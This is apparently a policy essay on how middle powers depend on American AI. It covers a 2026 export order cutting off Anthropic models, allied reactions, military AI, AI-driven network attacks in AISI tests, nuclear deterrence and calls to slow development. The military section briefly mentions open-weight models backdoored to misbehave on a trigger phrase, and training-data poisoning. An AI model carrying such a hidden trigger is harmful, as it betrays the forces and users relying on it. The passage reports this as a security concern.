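On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about misuse. Foreign organisations had to wait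 longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce issued its order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never on anything like this scale.

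Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two powers Commerce cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power could justify a ban on Canadians.

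It is also doubtful that using an AI model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in 2026 Congress was still considering a bill to change this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see the model's answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. But Commerce's own rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

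These doubts did not help customers on 12 June, because a company that faces criminal penalties will normally obey first and argue later. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Whether or not it was lawful, the letter gave the US government the means to cut off foreign users, which Farrell and Newman had found it lacked for the internet.

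The government's ability to monitor users may grow too. Anthropic already kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. After the order, it changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It also agreed to give the government its reports on security threats before publishing them.

### The allies' response

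Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). He urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they turned access on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

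Macron wanted countries like France to get advanced models as "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The European Commission thought the EU had already earned that status. Its spokesman challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe, Bertuzzi reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026).

Politicians elsewhere in Europe drew different lessons, and many called for Europe to speed up work on its own models, with Mistral as the obvious candidate (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, preferred smaller, more efficient models and doubted that a gap of a few percentage points justified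 the cost of an all-out race.

The EU had started on its own plan before the order. On 3 June the Commission proposed a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but it had not settled how to pay for the package. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, leaving American companies free to compete for the rest.

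The trusted-partner idea has produced little that is public. In August, when the White House finished its rules for reviewing new models, it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unresolved whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with other governments.

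### How much harm did the cut do?

The evidence of harm is thin. Legion alleges that losing the models significantly affected its business, but no court had tested this claim when it sued. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. They had used it for three days at most, so few could have reorganised their work around it, and most could go back to what they had used the week before.

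By a rough calculation, briefly losing access to one model does limited damage. Suppose AI makes a software company 20% more productive, and the newest model accounts for 3 of those 20 percentage points. If the company loses only the newest model for 19 days, it loses about 0.13% of its normal yearly output. If it loses all AI for 19 days, it loses about 0.9%, plus the cost of reorganising the work twice. Either loss could be much worse for a company with a deadline in those 19 days.

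The order also gives little indication of what would happen if the United States cut off all its AI and cloud services. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, so it could lose access to hospital records and payroll systems as well as chatbots. Switching to open-weight models would solve only part of that problem, and only for organisations with machines to run them.

Washington also did not use the order to coerce an ally. It made no public demand of France or Japan in return for restoring access, and American customers lost the models along with everyone else. The episode is strong evidence that the US government can end access within hours, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to win a dispute over tariffs or territory, when it would have to weigh the lost sales and the damage to its alliances.

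Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that controlling access unilaterally could increase American leverage in the short term but lead allies to depend less on American AI later. A government that wants to keep its leverage therefore has a reason to use that leverage rarely.

### Slower ways to withhold AI

A country may also never get access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its earlier Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to about 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Anthropic, rather than a government, chose those countries, and banks and power companies elsewhere had to wait for a tool that could find weaknesses in their software. Although the restriction had a good safety reason, countries outside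 the programme were still exposed.

The government's role in model releases grew in June. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the order ruled out compulsory licences. Yet on 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

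The Center, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as effectively a licensing system, because companies know what can happen if they refuse. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation came to much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The main difficulty for a foreign buyer is that the criteria are secret, so a hospital in Madrid can't plan around them as it could around a published rule that delays new models by 60 days.

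According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the rules exclude open-weight models and don't restrict them after release. The US government therefore has the most control over closed American models, which middle powers would find hardest to replace.

Chip controls work more slowly, and the United States has aimed them mainly at China. According to an article in Lawfare, they are a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose between many models, according to the same article. The controls therefore didn't stop China from winning customers, although OpenRouter's users may care more about price than users elsewhere. But the controls may have had some effect, since Chinese executives still describe chips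 as their main constraint.

| What a middle power loses | How soon it would notice | What it would still have |
|---|---|---|
| One company's newest model | Within hours, but the effect may be small | Older models and other companies' models |
| All American models and cloud services | Within hours | Open-weight models, if it has machines to run them |
| Early access to new models | Gradually, as other countries pull ahead | Everything it used before |
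| New chips | After months or years | The chips it has already installed |

### Pax Silica and China's alternative

The United States is also trying to organise its partners' supply chains through Pax Silica, an alliance it leads that aims to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals and to counter Chinese AI development. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. The EU was preparing to join when the June order arrived.

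Membership of Pax Silica did not protect anyone on 12 June, when users in Tokyo and London lost Fable 5 at the same time as users in countries outside the alliance. The alliance mainly covers the lower layers of the AI stack, where the United States needs its partners' help. The order concerned models, which the partners depend on the United States to supply. A country that joined could reasonably ask for a promise of continued access to models in return for its help with chips.

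China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which it presents as a way for countries, especially developing ones, to share in AI and help set rules for it. This may appeal to governments that Pax Silica leaves out. But a country that relied on Chinese models would still depend on a foreign government, and China is working on its own export licences.

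In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft American letter about "duplicative initiatives", a phrase that suggests Washington would rather its partners did not divide their efforts between competing groups. But a middle power that can join both groups has leverage, because each group's leader has to offer it something to keep it. If it has to choose, it loses some of that leverage while becoming more dependent on the side it picks.

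### Would a national model remove the risk?

Japan's Noetra project illustrates how a middle power can protect itself from one kind of cutoff by building its own AI. Once Noetra has trained its models for robots and factories and runs them on its own machines, Japanese factories could keep using them in a dispute, even if the US government ordered American AI companies to cut off Japan's access to theirs.

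However, Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, whose sale the US government can restrict. If the processors wear out after six years and Noetra spreads its purchases evenly, it will need about 4,600 new ones a year to stay the same size. After three years without deliveries, it would have only half its processors left. A cutoff would also immediately stop it from expanding, which would matter more if its competitors were growing quickly.

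The United States seems unlikely to cut off Japan, a close ally, but US rules can change quickly. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden-era limits on chip imports four months after their announcement. Japan would have done well under those limits, but many other middle powers would not have.

Noetra therefore gives Japan years instead of hours to respond to American decisions, though it doesn't free Japan from them. Japan could use that time to negotiate, find other suppliers or move the most important work to smaller models. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how much Japan would lose in a sudden cutoff, and the project covers only part of that loss, because a model for factory robots can't replace a closed American model that a bank uses to check its software.

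### What protects a buyer

A second supplier is the obvious protection, but its country matters. Suppose, for illustration, that in a crisis each AI company has a 5% chance of failing its customers for its own reasons, and that there is also a 2% chance that Washington cuts off access to every American company.

| What the buyer relies on | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| One American company | 6.9% |
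| Two American companies | 2.2% |
| Three American companies | 2.0% |
| One American company and an open-weight model on the buyer's own machines, which fails 5% of the time | 0.3% |

A third American supplier adds almost no protection against a cutoff, because one government order could cover all three. An open-weight model helps much more, even if it is weaker, provided the buyer has practised switching to it. HSF Kramer, a law firm, advises businesses to review their contracts and contingency plans for the sudden loss of a critical model. A ministry could go further and spend one day a year working without its main supplier to find out which services stop.

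A domestic data centre protects a country from a cutoff only if the country also controls the model and the people who operate the machines. The June order depended on the user's nationality, so a French civil servant would have lost Fable 5 whether it ran in Virginia or in Paris.

Foreign customers' best protection in June may have been that Anthropic could not separate them from American customers. The US government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, so it had a reason to settle the matter quickly. That reason will weaken as companies get better at checking nationality. A future government could then cut off a single country without any American customer noticing.

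### What suppliers could withhold in return

Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* points out that even the United States cannot develop AI alone. In principle, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could respond to a cutoff of US models by withholding lithography machines, chips and memory, respectively.

How quickly a cutoff would do harm depends on the product. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, chip factories that already had them could keep producing, although they would eventually need spare parts and servicing. Cutting off high-bandwidth memory would probably have a faster effect, because every new AI chip needs some. If South Korea stopped selling it, Nvidia's production would suffer once stocks ran out, perhaps within weeks or months. Micron, an American company, also makes this memory but could not quickly replace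 South Korea's supply.

Retaliation would hurt the countries that tried it. South Korea would lose some of its most valuable exports, and its customers would start paying competitors to expand. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California, so the US could respond by blocking its export. South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military support, which they would hesitate to risk over access to AI models.

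These suppliers could use their position more easily before a dispute begins. The Netherlands or South Korea could ask the United States for a written promise of, say, six months' notice before it restricts a model that their public services already use, with an exception for emergencies. The promise might not survive a serious crisis, but it would make an order like the one in June harder to issue casually. Belgium could ask for the same promise but has much less to offer in return, so it would do better to negotiate through the EU. A country that hardly uses AI has little access to lose. If it later wants to buy access, though, it will have little to bargain with unless it supplies something AI developers need, such as minerals.

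## Does a country without its own AI lose military strength?

Dependence on foreign AI worries governments most in defence, because an army that loses access to a foreign model during a war may not be able to go back to older software, as a bank usually could. The worry combines three claims: armed forces need AI, they need AI made at home, and a lead in AI could overturn the military balance. A country can accept the first claim and still reject the other two.

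### What AI has done in current wars

Much of the evidence people cite is about drones, which don't need AI. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon writes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine stall Russian advances. People flew most of those drones by remote control. Azerbaijan had also bought its best drones from Turkey and Israel, so it won with imported technology.

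AI's own effect is clearest at the end of a drone's flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. Software that recognises the target lets the drone finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then achieve what had taken eight or nine. This wartime estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would matter to an army short of drones. The software runs on a small chip inside the drone and has little to do with frontier models.

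AI also helps armies choose targets faster. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system in exercises, matched a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving each one. The magazine's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, which would mean up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied that it let a machine identify militants. Both accounts describe the speed of targeting rather than military success.

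The claim that armies need AI is well supported for small, specialised systems. There is much less public evidence that a frontier model has changed the outcome of a battle.

### Who benefits from a military invention

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that which countries benefit from a military innovation depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and chain of command to use it well. The cost depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Forces that fund experiments and have few old routines to protect find the organizational changes easier.

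Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan developed the idea further, and very few navies followed them. Suicide bombing, which Horowitz also studied, costs almost nothing but requires an organisation to restructure itself around the tactic. Some new groups adopted it quickly, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA never did. A cheap but disruptive innovation can therefore favour a poor, flexible force over a rich, established one.

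AI for drones looks cheap and disruptive. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024. An army can also avoid the cost of training a frontier model by renting one. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected military leads to be short if the important advances came from commercial companies, since other countries could buy them too, and longer if they came from secret military research.

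The theory resembles Ding's account of how technologies spread through economies, and it is similarly encouraging for a middle power. But it assumes that the technology is for sale, and a well-organised army gains little from a model that its supplier won't provide.

### Cheap attacks on computer networks

Frontier models matter most to a country's security in hacking. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).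 According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The test therefore can't show that a model could break into a well-guarded defence ministry from outside. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware, in which the model succeeded on 39% of the "hard" challenges but solved none of the "elite" ones.

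The simulated network, however, may have been more secure than many companies' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

A state without access to these models for defence mainly has to wait longer for similar capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models from 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Users can often remove the safeguards from open models.

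Suppose that an open model is released five months after the closed model it matches, and that a country needs three months to find and repair the weaknesses such a model can exploit. If the country gets the closed model as soon as it is released, it finishes repairs two months before attackers can download the open one. If it has to wait for the open model, it starts repairs when attackers get the same model, and is exposed for three months. If the gap between the releases shrank to two months, even a country with early access would be exposed for a month.

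AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for the larger jumps in ability after February 2026. A longer gap would give privileged defenders more time, but it would also leave everyone else exposed for longer to any hostile state that had its own frontier model or had bypassed the safeguards on someone else's.

Running the models costs so little that even a small state or a criminal gang can afford it. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

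Defence is harder because it requires people to change how they work, as Horowitz's theory would suggest. Haigh recommends repairing flaws within hours instead of days, taking old systems offline, keeping backups and practising recovery. These are established practices, and none requires a frontier model. In May 2025 NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* had already predicted a growing gap between organisations that could keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and those that couldn't. Britain has some of the best access to frontier models outside the United States, yet a hack that Engadget describes as AI-powered took down some of its welfare ministry's online services for days.

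### Does military AI have to be made at home?

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argues that armies using foreign models give up sovereignty. He would gain if European armies agreed, but a foreign supplier could switch a model off, change how it behaves, or learn what an army is planning from the questions its officers ask.

Armed forces have accepted similar dependence for decades. Britain builds its own nuclear warheads but carries them on missiles from a pool it shares with the United States, which maintains the missiles. Many European air forces fly American jets that need American spare parts and software. They accept this because the jets are better than anything their countries could build alone and because they expect the United States to remain an ally.

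That expectation can be wrong. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed once Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal. This is a clearer case of coercion than the order that shut down Fable 5, because Washington wanted Ukraine's agreement and got it.

A cutoff would also take effect faster with AI than with jets, which could keep flying for months on the parts an air force already had. An army can avoid suddenly losing access by running the model on its own machines, which also keeps its questions private. It doesn't need to have trained the model itself, since it could hold a copy of a closed model's weights under contract or download open ones.

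The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though, and Western armies have reason to distrust them. Someone could have trained a model to behave badly only when its input contains a particular phrase, and the army might not notice. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data, may be easier than people had believed. A weaker model from a trusted country may therefore be the better choice for the most sensitive military work.

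### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has more AI companies than any other country, but its defence department could not get one of them, Anthropic, to accept its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

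According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The designation punished Anthropic, but it didn't give the Pentagon control of Claude. A government that wants a particular model on its own terms needs the developer's consent or a law that compels it. The court's reasoning also supports Mensch's argument. If an American developer's influence over its models is a risk to the American government, a foreign army buying the same model has at least as much reason to worry.

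Having a leading AI company of its own wouldn't necessarily protect a middle power from a supplier's refusal. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI or Google after falling out with Anthropic, whereas France would have few domestic alternatives if Mistral refused a request. The French parliament could pass a law binding Mistral, but not one binding an American company. Even so, Mistral's engineers could resign, and a law can't make a company's models as good as its rivals'. A buyer probably gets more control from holding a model's weights, employing people who can adapt them, and agreeing on permitted uses before signing the contract than from having a domestic supplier.

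Europe is putting more money into military AI. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, cites estimates that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. The German company Helsing, which makes AI software and drones, raised €600 million in one funding round in June 2025. For comparison, Amazon plans to spend $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment about every 13 days in 2026.

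These amounts are far too small to pay for frontier models, but drone guidance and targeting software cost much less. Bego argues that military orders could help smaller countries' AI industries grow, as Cold War contracts did for Silicon Valley. She also thinks closer ties between armies and technology companies could increase distrust between countries and push them towards incompatible systems. That would hurt a European alliance whose armies have to fight together. Investment shows what investors expect governments to buy, and Bego doesn't assess how well the technology works in battle.

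### Could AI cancel out nuclear weapons?

One claim is that a country with far better AI could disarm a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. AI might undermine this by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, by making missile defence nearly perfect, or by hacking the systems leaders use to command their nuclear forces. Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that research done with AI could make a disarming strike practical. A country that could carry one out would have a decisive strategic advantage.

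Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. A disarming strike has to destroy almost every weapon at about the same time, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. The table gives the chance of destroying every weapon if each attempt succeeds independently of the others.

| Separate targets | 90% success against each | 99% success against each | 99.9% success against each |
|---|---|---|---|
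| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | Practically zero | 13% | 82% |

Even with a 99% chance of destroying each target, an attack on 200 targets would leave two on average, and each could carry several warheads. The defender can also add decoys and move its launchers at random. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

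The attacker's best hope is that the attempts are not independent, because one flaw in a shared command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon's answer is to disconnect such systems from outside networks much more strictly, and he points out that disabling communications would only stop the weapons temporarily. Even perfect missile defence wouldn't guarantee protection, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

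His argument is weaker for small arsenals. Britain normally keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only that one, and the rest would be easy targets in port. A 50% chance of finding it would give the attacker nearly a 50% chance of disarming Britain. If ten submarines were at sea and the attacker had a separate 50% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten would be about 0.1%. Britain could send more submarines to sea in a crisis, but keeping them there permanently would require a larger fleet.

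Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy largely agree with Fearon. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they argued that AI can't bring total dominance as long as rivals keep a secure second-strike capability, even if the leader gains a huge economic and conventional military advantage.

Rendall and colleagues have two replies. The first is that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. A government that thought its weapons were vulnerable might fire early in a crisis, or let AI decide when to launch. They think weaker states that were losing ground might be tempted to automate launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. This is compatible with Fearon's view, since he also worries about mutual fear in a crisis and about the arms races that countermeasures could set off.

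Their second reply is that Fearon too quickly discounts superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can say what it could do. Viruses killed people even when people found them hard to conceive of. Fearon answers that a government can't plan if AI is assumed to be capable of anything. No defence would work against such an AI, and racing to build it first would make little sense, because citizens couldn't safely trust even their own leaders with it. This second reply therefore does little to support racing, although it is a reason to doubt any promise that nuclear deterrence will survive.

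### Countries without nuclear weapons

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can fall behind in AI and still be very hard to conquer. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

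Most middle powers don't have nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence protects them only if an ally will risk nuclear war on their behalf. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker defeat a non-nuclear country or seize territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Better targeting could, for example, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

He guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers once both have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors and drones can find them. He also suggests that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms factories far more productive. That would take years and depend heavily on good organisation, so a middle power with strong industry could benefit without having invented the AI.

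### Riding out the arrival of AGI

If a lead in AI probably won't bring victory but the fear of such a lead could start a war, a leading power might do better to make itself hard to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends this for the United States. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each superpower learned to "ride out" an attack and still respond.

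Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many choices open as possible. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A government that believed it could survive coming second would have less reason to cut corners on safety or attack a rival's data centres.

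*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the paper, objects that nobody could withstand an AI that kept improving itself faster than its rivals could respond. That is a serious problem if an intelligence explosion happens, because a countermeasure that takes two years to build is no use against a threat that changes every month. The review also warns that China might see stronger American defences as preparation for an attack. But the strategy is useful in many other futures, because backups and protected power supplies help against ordinary hackers and storms as well as a hostile state with AGI.

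Smaller states could copy much of this. Making hospitals, power grids and government records harder to disable costs far less than building a frontier model, and a July 2026 RAND paper argues that resilience to AI risks may become a source of national advantage. Early in Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine quickly copied important government data to foreign companies' data centres, beyond the reach of Russian missiles. This made it safer from Russia but more dependent on companies like Amazon and Microsoft.

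Countermeasures are harder for a middle power to develop, because its engineers need to see what the newest models can do. Britain gets this access through AISI, and other countries could ask for shared test results or early warnings in return for hosting data centres or supplying parts. Countries without nuclear weapons would still need an ally to deter an invasion, since territory is harder to recover after an attack than records are to restore.

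Foreign hackers can use AI against a country that hardly uses it, because the country's tax office and army still run on computers, often old ones that nobody has maintained for years. A simple first step is to disconnect or replace those machines, which would protect the country more than buying an AI system to guard them.

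## How does the race affect safety rules and calls to slow down?

Politicians and companies object to safety rules for AI developers, and to proposals that developers slow down, on the grounds that these would help China. The objection carries the most weight in the United States, which has a lead to lose, but governments without a lead have started to use it too.

### Who wants to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Roussel and colleagues, but no leading developer paused.

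FLI launched its second attempt, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would therefore not cover today's products or a model that was superhuman at only one job, such as designing drugs. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how anyone could tell before a training run that it would produce superintelligence.

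Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the call's first signatories. The list also includes people from American national security, such as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon signed too. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says the call only demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense.

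In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. This doesn't support the conclusion of FLI's president, Max Tegmark, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, since a person can want more regulation and still want to win. A year later, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Neither 64% figure shows how many people would still want a slowdown if they expected China to carry on.

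In 2026 some of the calls came from inside the industry. Workers at leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in July (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). That month the AI Futures Project, a research group whose authors include a former OpenAI researcher, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed. Altman promised to slow down without waiting for Congress but added that "pacing is not stopping" (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

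### "If we slow down, they win"

The argument against all of these proposals is that a government can slow its own developers but not its rival's. If superintelligence is possible, slowing down will delay it only a little, and the country that refused to wait will build it. The cautious country will face at least as much danger of catastrophe as before. It will also have lost its say in how the technology is used, and it won't get another chance if the rival's lead is decisive. Someone can accept everything the Statement's signatories believe about the danger and still make this argument, because it matters more who is in charge of the work when the danger is greater.

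James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, replied to the Statement in the month it appeared. Roussel and colleagues quote his warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, he cited the Alibaba chief executive's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that the money is spread over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026, so it is better evidence of ambition than of a rival about to take the lead.

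American officials have made the same argument for years. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount. In 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety, calling its requirements "onerous", and committed the government to American "global AI dominance". Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

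The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the Sanders–Casar bill would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks, and that Americans would forgo medical and economic benefits (ITIF, 2026). Some campaigners for a ban concede much of this. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a purely domestic ban on new data centres, partly because developers could keep working on superintelligence without them. It calls for a global prohibition that countries would accept on condition that others did too, so that none is put at a disadvantage.

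Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In 2026 he proposed slowing down, but by no more than the American lead over China, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

### Would the rival be less careful?

The objection assumes that China would keep going and that it would be less careful. There is good evidence for the first assumption. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay on pacing, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

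The evidence for carelessness is much weaker. Gao also wanted restrictions on any system that could exceed its design limits or rewrite its own goals, and Gong called for compulsory incident reporting. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. China has also required security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023, but much of that review concerns political content, so it reveals little about how a Chinese laboratory would handle a system that might escape control. Advisers' speeches don't settle the question either, because advisers don't decide when to stop a training run.

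Competition has also affected how Chinese experts interpret American calls for restraint. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Qi presents the two American camps as agreeing on what matters, containing China. Amodei gave some grounds for this reading by arguing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have time to be careful. A Chinese reader can reasonably take that as a plan to slow down only after China does.

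### How much of the lead would a slowdown cost?

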